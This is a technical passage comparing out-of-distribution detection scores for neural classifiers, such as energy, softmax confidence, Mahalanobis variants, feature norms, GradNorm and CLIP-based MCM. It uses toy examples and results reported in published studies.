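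This holds for other points too. Moving up from A by a distance t lowers the log density by t²/2 and raises ½Q by t²/2, so the energy stays the same. Moving outward from A along the horizontal axis lowers the log density by t²/2 but raises ½Q by 2t + t²/2, so the negative energy increases by 2t no matter how improbable the point becomes. Energy and density are sure to agree only when the inputs being compared have the same Q.

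Morteza and Li (2021), in *Provable Guarantees for Understanding Out-of-distribution Detection*, use nearly the same example in one dimension, with means of 2 and −2 and a variance of 1. They note that the MSP is close to 1 above 4 and below −4, where hardly any training data lie, and that a strict enough threshold on it can reject points around the origin, between the two classes. They judge detectors against an ideal one that accepts an input if the density of the training data there exceeds a threshold. This standard is reasonable when nothing is known about the OOD inputs, but the likelihood ratio in the previous section would be better if their distribution were known.

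### Ordinary training does not fix the energy

The cross-entropy loss does not determine the energy of a trained network, because it depends only on the class probabilities, and adding the same function of h to every logit leaves them unchanged. For example, subtracting 2y from both logits of the toy classifier changes its weight vectors from (2, 0) and (−2, 0) to (2, −2) and (−2, −2). The classifier still assigns every input the same probabilities, so its loss and accuracy are the same. But the maximum logit and negative energy of C both fall from 2 to −6, which puts its maximum logit below D's −2.

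This lowers the maximum logit at C, which is far from both classes, but raises it from 2 to 10 at C's mirror image (2, −4), which is just as far away. The mirror image is then level with B. No linear function can lower the maximum logit at both points. The log density falls in every direction away from the data because of its quadratic term, −½Q, which a linear layer can't produce.

The freedom can even reverse a ranking. Liu and colleagues observe that the logarithm of the MSP is the energy computed after subtracting the maximum logit from all the logits. The negative energy then equals −log MSP, so it is highest for the least confident inputs. A's negative energy becomes 0.0003 and D's becomes 0.69, although no class probability has changed.

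The standard argument for energy as a density score avoids this problem by assumption. *Revisiting Energy-Based Model for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) starts from a joint density for inputs and classes that is proportional to exp(z_k). The negative energy then equals log p(x) plus log Z, where Z is a normalizing constant. A detector can leave out log Z because it is the same for every input. The algebra is right, but there is no reason to expect training with an ordinary classification loss to produce a joint density of this form. Morteza and Li illustrate this with the two sets of logits derived above, −½D_k and z_k. Both give the correct class probabilities, but only the energy of −½D_k follows the density.

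Some classes receive systematically larger logits than others, so *TriScore* (2026) subtracts each class's average logit before computing the energy. This also changes the softmax probabilities, because the amount subtracted differs between classes.

**What weight decay selects.** Most training adds weight decay, a penalty on the sum of the squared weights. This does single out one version of the energy. Adding a vector a to all K weight vectors changes the penalty by

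2a·(w_1 + … + w_K) + K‖a‖²,

so among all classifiers with the same probabilities, the cheapest is the one whose weight vectors sum to zero. The original toy weights do, and the sum of their squares is 8, compared with 16 after subtracting 2y. Weight decay thus favours the version in which A and C tie. In the general Gaussian model, zero-sum weights amount to measuring Q from the average of the class means instead of from the origin. That is a sensible choice of centre, but it still leaves the energy without its quadratic term.

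How quickly does training get there? The cross-entropy gradients for the K weight vectors always sum to zero. Gradient descent without weight decay therefore leaves the sum of the weights at its random starting value, while weight decay shrinks the sum by a fixed factor at every step. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a decay of 0.0005, for example, about 2% of it would be left after 78,000 steps. (Optimizers such as Adam, which rescale the gradient of each weight separately, don't preserve the sum in this way.)

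Zero-sum weights have a surprising consequence for the comparison between energy and confidence. If the weights sum to zero, the average logit is the same for every input. Since log p_k is the logit z_k minus the negative energy, averaging over the classes gives

negative energy = constant − (log p_1 + … + log p_K) / K.

In this model the overall level of the logits is constant, so the energy can be computed from the softmax probabilities alone. The usual argument for energy, that it keeps the level the softmax discards, therefore doesn't apply. Energy can still be a better score than the MSP, because it depends on the average log probability, which is sensitive to tiny probabilities that hardly affect the largest one. In the toy example, the less likely class has a probability of about 3 in 10,000 at A and 4 in 100 billion at B. The MSP differs by only 0.0003 between the two points, while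 the negative energy differs by 8.

### Subtracting a background

The term Q is the only thing that distinguishes C from A, but it isn't always useful. In a feature space with hundreds of dimensions, many directions may have nothing to do with the classes, and ordinary variation along them adds noise to the distance. Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, proposed to remove it by subtracting a second distance. They fit a single "background" Gaussian, with mean μ_0 and covariance Σ_0, to all the training features without regard to class. The relative Mahalanobis distance is

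D_k − D_0, where D_0 = (h − μ_0)ᵀ Σ_0⁻¹ (h − μ_0),

and the score is the negative of its smallest value over the classes.

In the toy example, the background has its mean at the origin. Its horizontal variance is 5, of which 1 comes from the spread within each class and 4 from the separation of the means. Its vertical variance is 1, the same as within a class. The covariance is therefore diag(5, 1):

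| Point | Squared distance to nearest mean | Squared distance to background | Relative distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.8 | −0.8 |
| B | 16 | 7.2 | 8.8 |
| C | 16 | 16.8 | −0.8 |
| D | 4 | 0 | 4 |

C looks like A again because the two class means don't differ vertically, so y² has the same weight in both distances and cancels. The horizontal part doesn't cancel, and B now has the worst score of the four. The relative score equals 4|x| − 4 − 0.8x², which rises until |x| = 2.5 and then falls. Like the confidence scores, it ignores y, but like a distance, it eventually penalizes inputs with large |x|.

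Because D_0 is the same for all classes, half the negative relative distance to class k is also the logit z_k plus a common term, and a softmax over these values again gives the original class probabilities. Apart from a factor of two, the maximum logit, the Mahalanobis score and the relative score differ only in the term they add to all the logits.

Ren and colleagues interpret the relative distance as a likelihood ratio between the nearest class and the background. This score is appropriate if OOD inputs resemble the training data as a whole but no particular class, which is plausible for near-OOD inputs and much less so for far-OOD inputs.

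Their analysis of a CIFAR-100 classifier with CIFAR-10 as OOD data supports this explanation. They split the Mahalanobis distance into contributions from the principal directions of the covariance matrix. In the 120 directions with the largest variance, OOD images were farther from the class means than ID images. In the remaining directions, the distances were about the same for both sets, but they made up so much of the total that they obscured the difference. Subtracting the background reduced the contributions of these remaining directions almost to zero. In a simulation where ID and OOD data differed in only one dimension, the subtraction raised the AUROC from 83% to 100%.

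The results without pre-training are also what one would expect if the relative score discards much of what separates distance from confidence:

| ID and OOD data | Mahalanobis | Relative Mahalanobis | MSP |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, CIFAR-10 | 74.9% | 81.0% | 80.1% |
| CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | 88.5% | 89.7% | 89.3% |
| Known and new bacteria (genomics) | 53.1% | 69.0% | 66.5% |

In each row, the AUROC of the relative score is closer to that of the MSP than to that of the original distance, sometimes much closer and sometimes only slightly. But similar AUROCs don't prove that the two scores rank inputs similarly.

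The benefit depends on the network. Using features from the language model BERT, pre-trained but not fine-tuned on the task, the relative distance raised the AUROC for detecting unknown requests to a dialogue system from 75.5% to 92.0%. After fine-tuning, both distances reached about 98%. On a fine-tuned vision transformer, with CIFAR-100 as ID and CIFAR-10 as OOD data, the plain distance was slightly better, at 94.4% against 93.1%. Ren and colleagues conjecture that fine-tuning removes most of the directions irrelevant to the classes, so the subtraction has little effect. On the genomics data, however, the relative distance still led by 16 points after fine-tuning.

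*Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Dynamic Covariance Calibration* (2025) also reports that the plain distance is weak on near-OOD data and that adjusting the covariance matrix improved both the plain and the relative distance. But low-variance directions can also help detection. Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz (2025), in *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection*, recomputed the score on ImageNet models using only some of the principal directions. A vision transformer pre-trained on the larger ImageNet-21k achieved its best FPR95 mostly with the low-variance directions. For such a model, it would be a mistake to dismiss points like C as indistinguishable from A.

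### Scoring by the density itself

If density is the goal, a detector can restore the missing term and use all the distances together. Morteza and Li call this score GEM, for Gaussian mixture based energy measurement:

GEM = log(exp(−½D_1) + … + exp(−½D_K)).

The score log Σ_k exp(−½D_k) is the negative energy with −½D_k in place of the logits, and it equals log p(h) up to a constant. For the toy points it is 0, −8, −8 and −1.31, as listed in the log-density column of the first table. If some classes are more common than others, weighting each class's exponential by the class frequency keeps the score equal to log p(h) up to a constant.

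GEM is the optimal density score under the Gaussian assumption, whereas the Mahalanobis score takes only the nearest class into account. In practice this makes almost no difference. Morteza and Li report an FPR95 of 57.03% for GEM with CIFAR-100 as ID data, compared with 57.01% for the Mahalanobis score and 73.60% for energy. Their headline improvement of 16.57 points over energy thus comes entirely from replacing logits with distances. With CIFAR-10 as ID data, GEM and the Mahalanobis score were at 37.2% and 37.0%, and energy did better than both, at 33.0%, though its AUROC was lower. (They took the figures for the other scores from Liu and colleagues.)

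The near-tie follows from the formula. Like negative energy, GEM is a smoothed maximum, so with ten classes it exceeds minus half the smallest squared distance by at most 2.3, and by almost nothing if one class is much closer than the rest. For Gaussian features with 512 dimensions, half the squared distance from an input to its own class mean averages 256 with a standard deviation of 16, so this correction rarely changes the order of two inputs.

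Other distributions also lead to linear logits. Peng, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *CONJNORM*, generalize the argument from Gaussians to exponential families, a broad group of distributions that includes the gamma and Poisson. In place of the squared distance they use a Bregman divergence, which measures how far a convex function φ lies above its tangent at μ:

d(h, μ) = φ(h) − φ(μ) − (h − μ)·∇φ(μ).

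When φ(h) = ½hᵀΣ⁻¹h, d(h, μ_k) is half the squared Mahalanobis distance. For any φ, the only part of d(h, μ_k) that isn't linear in h is φ(h), which doesn't depend on the class and so cancels in the softmax, as ½Q did. A softmax classifier with linear logits is therefore compatible with many feature distributions, and its good performance is only weak evidence that its features are Gaussian.

Each member of an exponential family has a density of the form exp(−d(h, μ_k) − g(h)), where g is also the same for all classes. Peng and colleagues treat g as a constant, which is correct for Gaussians but not in general. For Poisson-distributed counts, g grows roughly as half the logarithm of the count. Leaving out g, like leaving out ½Q, changes the density score but not the class probabilities. Their detector, ConjNorm, normalizes exp(−d) numerically for each class, so the result is still a proper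 density, though not necessarily the family member that motivated it.

ConjNorm takes φ to be half the square of a norm and searches for the norm that works best on each dataset. Peng and colleagues report that it lowers FPR95 by up to 13.25 points on CIFAR-100 and 28.19 on ImageNet compared with the previous best method. They object that GEM's alignment with the density depends on the classes being Gaussian. In a small example, replacing one of two Gaussian classes with a gamma distribution visibly spoiled the match.

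### Why unit-length features remove the conflict

Peng and colleagues also state that energy matches the density only if the integral of exp(z_k) over all feature vectors is the same for every class. With linear logits and no limit on the length of h, this integral is generally infinite, because exp(z_k) grows without bound in some directions. B moves away from the data in one of these directions, so its negative energy keeps rising.

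Fixing the length of the features solves this. Suppose every feature vector v and every class mean has length one, and the covariance is a multiple of the identity matrix, with variance 1/κ in each direction. Then

−½κ‖v − μ_k‖² = κμ_k·v − κ,

and the quadratic term has become a constant. What is left is a linear logit κμ_k·v. The corresponding distribution on the sphere is the von Mises–Fisher distribution, with density proportional to exp(κμ_k·v). Its normalizing factor depends only on κ and the number of dimensions, so it is the same for all classes.

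Burapacheep and Li (2024), in *Your Classifier Can Be Secretly a Likelihood-Based OOD Detector*, use this to build a score called INK. They train a network with unit-length features and class means, using the ordinary cross-entropy loss on the logits μ_k·v/τ, where τ = 1/κ. Their score is

τ log(exp(μ_1·v/τ) + … + exp(μ_K·v/τ)),

which is the negative energy multiplied by τ. They prove that if the classes are equally common and follow this distribution, the score is τ log p(v) plus a constant. Energy and density are then rank-equivalent. The equivalence applies to the value of τ in the score, and Burapacheep and Li chose τ = 0.05 for testing by validation. If training used another value, the score is the log density of a different mixture from the one the network was trained to fit.

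In the toy example, rescaling moves C to about (0.45, 0.89), far from the class direction (1, 0). With κ = 4, C's negative energy is 1.8 and A's is 4.0, so energy now distinguishes them, as the density does. But B still coincides with A, as it did for the nearest-neighbour score, so the conflict over B disappears only because rescaling removes B's length. A detector that uses only direction can't find OOD inputs that differ from ID inputs mainly in length.

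The identity-like covariance also matters, because with a general Σ, rescaling the features onto the sphere bounds vᵀΣ⁻¹v but does not make it constant.

### Are real features Gaussian?

Lee and colleagues supported the Gaussian assumption by showing that classifying by the nearest class mean is about as accurate as using the softmax. Classification depends only on which distance is smallest, and Q is the same in all of them, so this comparison can't test the part of the model that distinguishes the Mahalanobis score from the maximum logit. Morteza and Li describe the assumption as empirically validated, citing Lee and colleagues and a plot in which the classes form separate clusters. But separate clusters needn't be Gaussian, and Sun and colleagues had already rejected the assumption for individual classes with a normality test.

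In *Mahalanobis++*, Müller and Hein (2025) tested both assumptions, Gaussian shape and shared covariance, on ImageNet classifiers to find out why the Mahalanobis score works well on some models and badly on others. They used NINCO, a set of OOD images from which its creators removed any ID classes. The score wrongly accepted 58.2% of these images as ID with a SwinV2-B network but only 31.3% with a vision transformer trained by a recipe called augreg, although the SwinV2-B was the more accurate classifier.

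Their first test uses the lengths of the feature vectors. In high dimensions, vectors drawn from a Gaussian usually have almost the same length. With 1,024 independent dimensions of variance 1, the average length is about 32 and the standard deviation only 0.7. Müller and Hein drew samples from the Gaussians fitted to the SwinV2-B features, and these samples varied little in length, as expected. The real features varied far more in length, both between and within classes. They also had more extreme values along individual directions than a Gaussian would produce. The augreg transformer's features were close to the Gaussian prediction in both respects.

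To test the assumption of a shared covariance, they measured how much each class's variance deviates from the shared variance, averaged over random directions. The score was 0.26 for SwinV2-B and 0.24 for another transformer, DeiT3-B, but 0.05 for the augreg model. The augreg model, whose features fit the Gaussian model best, was also the one on which the Mahalanobis score worked well.

These violations directly affect detection. On SwinV2-B, inputs with short feature vectors had small Mahalanobis distances whether they were ID or OOD. The toy example shows how this can happen, since the distance detector accepts point D, which lies at the origin. The effect can be stronger in high dimensions. If the model held, a typical ID input with 1,024 features would have a squared distance of about 1,024 to its own class mean, because variation in every direction adds to the total. A vector at the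 origin has a squared distance of μ_kᵀΣ⁻¹μ_k, which can be much smaller. Müller and Hein suggest that this is why the Mahalanobis score often accepts plain black or single-colour images, which produce weak activations and so short feature vectors.

Their remedy, Mahalanobis++, rescales every feature vector to length one before estimating the means and the covariance. This reduced the variance deviation to 0.12 for SwinV2-B and 0.15 for DeiT3-B, and brought the values along individual directions closer to a Gaussian. The FPR95 fell from 42.5% to 34.9% on average over 44 ImageNet models and five OOD datasets, and from 58.2% to 31.3% for SwinV2-B on NINCO. With a SwinV2 model, the original score failed on 10 of 17 kinds of synthetic image meant to be easy to detect, and the new score failed on none.

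| Score | Mean FPR95 over 44 models |
|---|---|
| Negative energy | 53.0% |
| MSP | 52.7% |
| Maximum logit | 49.0% |
| Mahalanobis | 42.5% |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 41.8% |
| Relative Mahalanobis, unit-length features | 38.9% |
| Mahalanobis, unit-length features | 34.9% |

Rescaling the features to unit length helped all but three models, and two of those three were augreg transformers whose feature lengths were already regular. This is consistent with violations of the Gaussian model hurting the score, but rescaling also removes any influence of length, which alone might explain the gain. Vectors confined to a sphere also can't be exactly Gaussian. Subtracting the background made results worse on average once the features had unit length, which suggests that the two remedies partly address the same problem.

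Janiak and colleagues adjust the amount of rescaling by dividing h by ‖h‖^β, where β = 0 leaves the features unchanged and β = 1 gives them unit length. The best β varied considerably with the model and the dataset. To choose it without OOD data, they use the ID features to measure the number of directions in which nearby features vary and how steeply the variance within classes falls from one principal direction to the next, then multiply the two. Across models, a lower product correlated with better detection, and choosing β to minimize the product typically worked better than fixing β at 0 or 1.

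The algebra above relates distances to logits only in the last hidden layer. Distances can also be computed in earlier layers, as in the full version of Lee and colleagues' detector. *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection* (2026) applied Mahalanobis++ to the first block and the last hidden layer of a ResNet-18 and found that ID and OOD data separated very differently in the two. Even if Gaussians fit an early layer's features perfectly, the distances there would not be a function of the classifier's logits, because several nonlinear layers lie in between.

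## Feature length and feature angle inside confidence scores

Rescaling features to unit length changed how both energy and the Mahalanobis score ranked inputs, so the length of a feature vector must matter separately from its direction. Confidence scores mix the two, because the dot product in each logit is a product of two lengths and a cosine:

z_k = ‖w_k‖ · ‖h‖ · cos θ_k + b_k,

where θ_k is the angle between the feature vector h and the weight vector w_k. The cosine is 1 if the two vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

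Suppose for simplicity that every weight vector has length 1 and every bias is 0. Write c_k for cos θ_k, and number the classes so that c_1 is the largest cosine. The scores are then

largest cosine = c_1,

maximum logit = ‖h‖ · c_1,

MSP = 1 / (1 + exp(−‖h‖(c_1 − c_2)) + … + exp(−‖h‖(c_1 − c_K))),

negative energy = ‖h‖ · c_1 − log MSP.

The maximum logit multiplies the best cosine by the length. In the MSP, length multiplies the gaps between the best cosine and the others, so it acts like an inverse temperature and amplifies whatever preference the angles already give. Here is an example with three classes:

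| | Input P | Input Q | Input R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature length | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| Cosines | 0.6, 0.2, 0 | 0.6, 0.2, 0 | 0.3, 0.1, 0 |
| Logits | 3, 1, 0 | 6, 2, 0 | 3, 1, 0 |
| Largest cosine | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Maximum logit | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| MSP | 0.844 | 0.980 | 0.844 |
| Negative energy | 3.17 | 6.02 | 3.17 |

Q is P with its feature length doubled, which raises the MSP from 0.844 to 0.980 while the cosine stays at 0.6. R is as long as Q, but its cosines are half as large. This gives R the same logits as P, so no score computed from logits can distinguish the two. The toy points A and C tie for the same reason. C is √5 times as long as A, and its cosine with the class direction is smaller by a factor of √5.

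If one class has a higher cosine than all the others, the MSP approaches 1 as the feature vector gets longer, even if that cosine is low. The Mahalanobis score keeps the quadratic term, so it falls again once the feature vector is too long.

In real classifiers, weight vectors differ in length, so a class can have the largest logit without having the highest cosine similarity to the feature vector h. There are usually also biases, which don't grow with ‖h‖ and so matter most when h is short.

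### Training lengthens familiar features

Open-set recognition is closely related to OOD detection, and its unfamiliar inputs belong to new classes. In *Open-Set Recognition*, Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021) tracked feature length during training. They trained a small convolutional network, without biases in the last layer, on six of the ten CIFAR-10 classes and held back the other four as unknowns. Test images from known and unknown classes had features of similar length at first, but the features of the known classes grew substantially longer than those of the unknown classes as training went on. This happened with both 128-dimensional and two-dimensional features.

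The cross-entropy loss offers an explanation. With the simplifications above, lengthening h changes the loss for an image of class y at the rate

(p_1c_1 + … + p_Kc_K) − c_y.

For an image that the network classifies correctly, c_y is the largest cosine, so the rate is negative and a longer feature vector lowers the loss. If the network assigns high probability to a wrong class, the rate is positive and a shorter vector lowers the loss. Vaze and colleagues therefore expect training to lengthen the feature vectors of easy images and keep those of uncertain images short. They suggest that images from unknown classes also have short vectors because the network is uncertain about them. This is an extrapolation, since the loss never includes such images.

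They report that feature length alone performed remarkably well as a score in this experiment. They also recommend the maximum logit over the MSP because, they argue, the softmax cancels the length. This overstates the effect. The softmax cancels a constant added to every logit, but length multiplies the logits and so still changes the MSP, as the change from P to Q shows. The MSP does saturate, however: doubling Q's length again would raise its maximum logit from 6 to 12 but its MSP only from 0.980 to 0.9997.

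On identically trained networks, the maximum logit had a higher AUROC than the MSP on all six of their benchmarks, by 3.5 points on CIFAR-10 but only 0.3 on Tiny ImageNet. Better training mattered far more. Their final AUROCs were on average 15.6 points above the previously published MSP figures, and about 14 of those points came from longer training and better augmentation, with the MSP still as the score. (The published figures came from networks trained for only 30 epochs.)

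Across datasets and training methods, the correlation between classification accuracy and AUROC was 0.95. On ImageNet it was 0.88 for unknown classes similar to the training classes and 0.63 for dissimilar ones. These correlations fit the idea that a stronger classifier places known images farther from the origin in feature space, but accuracy could also raise AUROC in other ways.

### A classifier hidden in the layer

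Park, Chai and colleagues (2023) object in *Understanding the Feature Norm for Out-of-Distribution Detection* that this explanation isn't general. In their experiment, weight decay shortened features overall as training proceeded, but ID features remained clearly longer than OOD features. They propose instead that feature length is itself the confidence of a classifier.

Feature length is the L1 norm ‖h‖₁, the sum of the absolute values of the activations. The argument starts from a multilayer perceptron, a network of fully connected layers, without biases. Its hidden units are rectifiers such as ReLU, which sets negative values to zero. In such a network, the logits for any input equal a coefficient matrix times the activations of a chosen hidden layer. The coefficients depend on the input for earlier layers, but for the last hidden layer they are the classifier's weights.

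Now replace every coefficient with its sign, +1 or −1. This defines a hidden classifier with the logits

ψ_k = s_k1·h_1 + … + s_kd·h_d, where each s_ki is +1 or −1.

ReLU activations are never negative, so ψ_k is at most ‖h‖₁. The difference is exactly twice the total activation of the neurons that have a negative sign for class k. If all active neurons have a positive sign for the same class, the difference for that class is zero and the feature norm equals the hidden classifier's maximum logit.

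For example, take four neurons with activations (3, 2, 0, 0) and two classes with signs (+, +, −, −) and (−, −, +, +). The hidden logits are 5 and −5, and the L1 norm is 5.

The argument assumes that training aligns the active neurons closely enough with the signs of the correct class, and that the hidden classifier gives OOD inputs low confidence. For the second assumption, Park and colleagues rely on existing theory with its own regularity conditions. But low hidden confidence doesn't guarantee a short feature vector, because the confidence only bounds the norm from below. An OOD input with activations (3, 2, 3, 2) has hidden logits of 0 and 0, yet its norm is 10, twice that of the ID input. The conclusion that OOD features are short also requires that OOD inputs don't activate neurons of several classes at once.

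Park and colleagues tested the alignment on a five-layer perceptron trained on CIFAR-10. The hidden classifiers became more accurate during training, and the gap between norm and hidden confidence shrank as the signs came to agree.

A further experiment tested which training labels lead a ResNet-18 to separate ID from OOD inputs by feature length. When every image had the same label, the network didn't learn the separation. With random binary labels it did, but only for the ID images it had trained on. The separation extended to new ID images only if the images within a class were related in meaning or were altered copies of one image. Feature length can therefore reflect memorized images as well as familiar kinds of image.

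On a larger scale, the plain norm failed. For a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet with a contrastive loss, which pulls images of the same class together, its average AUROC was 58.0% and its FPR95 95.2%. Park and colleagues attribute this to the activation function. Because ReLU outputs zero for an inactive neuron, the norm gives no credit for neurons that correctly stay silent. Their corrected score, the negative-aware norm (NAN), divides the norm by the number of active neurons:

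NAN = ‖h‖₁ / (number of nonzero activations).

This is the average activation of the active neurons. In the four-neuron example it is 2.5 for both inputs, which removes the OOD input's advantage but doesn't separate the two. On ImageNet it raised the AUROC to 92.3% and cut the FPR95 to 31.6%, compared with 39.6% for negative energy. So most of the detection on that network came from how many neurons were active, which the hidden-classifier theorem alone doesn't explain.

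### GradNorm is a product of two factors

Huang, Geng and Li (2021), in *On the Importance of Gradients for Detecting Distributional Shifts in the Wild*, seem to use an entirely different kind of information. Their score, GradNorm, measures how strongly the network's weights would change if it were trained to give uniform class probabilities for the input. They start from the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another:

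KL = −(log p_1 + … + log p_K)/K − log K.

Its derivative with respect to logit k is p_k − 1/K, as in outlier exposure. The weight w_ki, which connects feature i to class k, affects only that logit, in proportion to h_i. Its derivative is therefore h_i(p_k − 1/K). Adding up the absolute values over all weights in the last layer gives

GradNorm = (|h_1| + … + |h_d|) · (|p_1 − 1/K| + … + |p_K − 1/K|).

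The first factor is the L1 length of the feature vector, and the second is the L1 distance of the softmax output from uniform. A detector can compute both in a forward pass, without gradients. Doubling P's features doubles the first factor and raises the second from 1.02 to 1.29, so feature length affects the score through both factors.

The distance from uniform also differs from the MSP in that it barely changes when a model is unsure between two similar classes out of 1,000. For the earlier dog photograph, whose MSP was only about 0.5 because two breeds tied, the distance from uniform is 1.990 out of a possible 1.998. Without the tie it would be 1.986.

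Huang and colleagues tested the factors separately on a ResNetv2-101 trained on ImageNet, averaging over four OOD datasets:

| Score | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 77.0% | 79.3% |
| Negative energy | 71.0% | 82.7% |
| Feature length only | 71.0% | 74.7% |
| Distance from uniform only | 73.2% | 81.7% |
| GradNorm, last layer | 54.7% | 86.3% |
| GradNorm, all layers | 69.4% | 81.1% |

The product does much better than either factor alone. Last-layer gradients add no information beyond the two factors, because the factorization is exact. Gradients from the rest of the network contain other information, but including them made detection worse. The evidence therefore supports combining length with confidence more than it supports using gradients.

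GradNorm depends on more than the logits, because its first factor includes parts of h that don't affect them. In the toy classifier, A and C have the same class probabilities, but the L1 length is 2 for A and 6 for C. GradNorm therefore gives C three times the score of A, while the Mahalanobis score ranks A above C.

Under the zero-sum condition from the previous section, the divergence alone equals negative energy minus a constant. Park and colleagues' ImageNet results fit this closely. Negative energy and divergence from the uniform prediction had FPR95 values within 0.01 points of each other on all four OOD datasets. On their CIFAR-10 network, the averages differed by five points, so the condition evidently doesn't hold everywhere.

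### Level and sharpness in image-text models

CLIP, a widely used image-text model, classifies an image by comparing its vector with a text vector for each class name. The logits are cosines, so the length of the image vector doesn't affect them. *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* (De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways to measure confidence from these cosines. The level is how well the image matches its best class in absolute terms, and the sharpness is the best cosine minus the average cosine.

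The detector MCM applies a softmax with temperature T to the cosines ℓ_k and takes the largest probability. To see what it measures, write each cosine as the average m plus a deviation δ_k, and let class 1 be the best. Then

MCM = exp(δ_1/T) / (exp(δ_1/T) + … + exp(δ_K/T)).

The average m has cancelled, as any common shift does in a softmax. If T is much larger than the range of the cosines, exp(δ_k/T) is about 1 + δ_k/T. The deviations sum to zero, which makes the denominator about K, and so

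MCM ≈ 1/K + δ_1/(KT).

At high temperature, MCM is approximately a rescaled sharpness, with an error that shrinks as (range of the cosines / T)². Negative energy at T = 1 is approximately log K + m + ½·(variance of the cosines), so it mostly follows the average, m. The maximum logit is m + δ_1, so it includes both the average and the sharpness.

Suppose there are ten class names. One image has a cosine of 0.30 with the best name and 0.20 with each of the others. A second image has cosines of 0.34 and 0.28. The second image has the higher maximum logit, 0.34 to 0.30. With T = 1, the first has the higher MCM score, 0.1094 to 0.1055, because the gap between its best cosine and the others is larger.

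In an ordinary classifier whose class weight vectors sum to zero, every input has the same average logit, so the maximum logit and the sharpness rank inputs in the same order. CLIP's class vectors come from a text encoder and need not sum to zero, so the two rankings may not match.

De la Jara and colleagues compared seven detectors on 17 ID datasets. On CUB-200, a set of 200 bird species, the maximum logit wrongly accepted 2% of OOD images and MCM accepted 23%. This is probably because a bird photograph matches many bird names well, so its logits are high but no single one stands out. MCM did better than the maximum logit on ImageNet, where the 1,000 class names are more varied and ID images tend to have one clear match. MCM was close to chance on satellite images and line drawings, which don't clearly match any one class name.

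Every detector had an FPR95 above 80% on at least one of the 17 datasets. Replacing CLIP with another image-text model changed which of five detectors was best in 7 of 13 settings. The number of class names also matters. De la Jara and colleagues found that the maximum logit fell further behind MCM as they counted more ImageNet classes as ID.

Some of the tests paired each ID dataset with its own OOD sets, but others used one ImageNet-based OOD set for different ID datasets. In the shared tests, changing the ID dataset also changes how far the ID images are from the OOD images. The reversals show that rankings don't transfer between settings, but they don't show that the subject of the images is always the cause.

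As a remedy, they convert the level, the sharpness and a detector's score to percentiles among ID images and keep the lowest of the three, so a high value on one can't make up for a low value on another. Their versions of level and sharpness also use parts of the image. This reduced MCM's average FPR95 from 42.6% to 30.5%. Replacing level and sharpness with entropy, logit variance or random noise didn't reproduce the gain.

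### When length misleads

Feature length detects OOD inputs only if they activate the network weakly, and many don't. Yu, Shin and colleagues (2022), in *Block Selection Method for Using Feature Norm in Out-of-distribution Detection*, found that OOD images often produced large activations in the last block of a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, and that the block before it separated them from ID images much better. To choose a block without using OOD data, they cut training images into nine pieces, shuffled the pieces, and selected the block in which the original images had the largest activations relative to the shuffled ones.

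With the selected block, the norm wrongly accepted 7% of house numbers, compared with 30% for negative energy. On photographs of places, it wrongly accepted 63%, compared with 44% for negative energy. Yu and colleagues connect this to visual complexity. House numbers and many textures are simpler than CIFAR-10 images and activate the filters less, while photographs of places are about as complex as CIFAR-10 images. A short feature vector may therefore mean that a picture is simple rather than unfamiliar. The method was also weak on an ImageNet ResNet-50, which they attribute to the structure of the network's blocks.

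Feature length can also make an in-distribution input look OOD. *Feature Density Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection via Normalizing Flows* (2024) gives the example of a perfect picture of a cat, which a density model can flag because its feature vector is unusually long. Rescaling features to unit length substantially improved the paper's flow-based method on far-OOD data.

Xiang and Zhang split the maximum logit into a cosine and a norm. They found that the score worked mainly because of the cosine and that the norm limited its effectiveness, which is nearly the opposite of what Vaze and colleagues concluded. Huang and colleagues found that length helped considerably, but they used another network and a different formula. There is no reason to expect the same answer for every network, since length alone had an AUROC of 74.7% on the ImageNet classifier of Huang and colleagues and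 58.0% on that of Park and colleagues.

Feature length also affects confidence and distance scores in opposite ways. When Müller and Hein shortened the features of OOD inputs to about half their length, the Mahalanobis score accepted all of them as ID. Shortening features lowers the maximum logit, so a confidence score would tend to reject the same inputs. Combining the two kinds of score can improve detection. Park and colleagues divided a Mahalanobis-type distance by NAN and obtained an FPR95 of 27.5% on ImageNet, compared with 42.9% for the distance alone and 31.6% for NAN alone.

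Feature length is the distance from the origin, which may not be the right point to measure from. Huang, Li and colleagues (2020) observed in *Feature Space Singularity for Out-of-Distribution Detection* that OOD features concentrate around a common centre, and they use the distance from that centre as the score. If the centre is at the origin, this score is the feature length.

### Training with normalised logits

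If features grow longer because length lowers the loss, a different loss can remove the incentive. Logit normalisation, or LogitNorm, divides the vector of logits z by its own length during training and computes the cross-entropy from

z / (τ‖z‖),

where τ is a temperature. Multiplying all the logits by the same positive number now leaves the loss unchanged, so the network can't reduce it by making features longer. The normalisation also limits confidence. With ten classes, the largest probability the network can output is about 0.24 at τ = 1 and 0.9998 at τ = 0.1, so τ has to be small for the network to fit its labels closely.

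Without biases, dividing the logits by ‖z‖ removes both the feature length and the overall size of the cosines, whereas normalising the features removes only their length. In the toy classifier without its biases, A and C both have logits of 4 and −4, and a new point E = (0.1, 5) has logits of 0.2 and −0.2. After logit normalisation, all three have 0.71 and −0.71. Feature normalisation would keep them apart, because their cosines with the class direction are 1, 0.45 and 0.02. A loss on normalised logits therefore doesn't distinguish E from A, even though E is a much worse match for the class direction.

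Ding, Liu and colleagues, in *Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Detection with Extended Logit Normalization*, report that LogitNorm causes feature collapse, meaning that the features lose much of their variety. They also note that training methods of this kind often reduce accuracy and work with only a few detection scores. They compare a feature vector's distance from the origin with its distance from the decision boundary. For two classes j and k, the distance to the boundary is

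|z_k − z_j| / ‖w_k − w_j‖,

which in the toy classifier is |x|, or 2 for A and C but 0.1 for E. Their own version of the loss has no hyperparameter to tune, and they report that it benefits a wide range of detectors.

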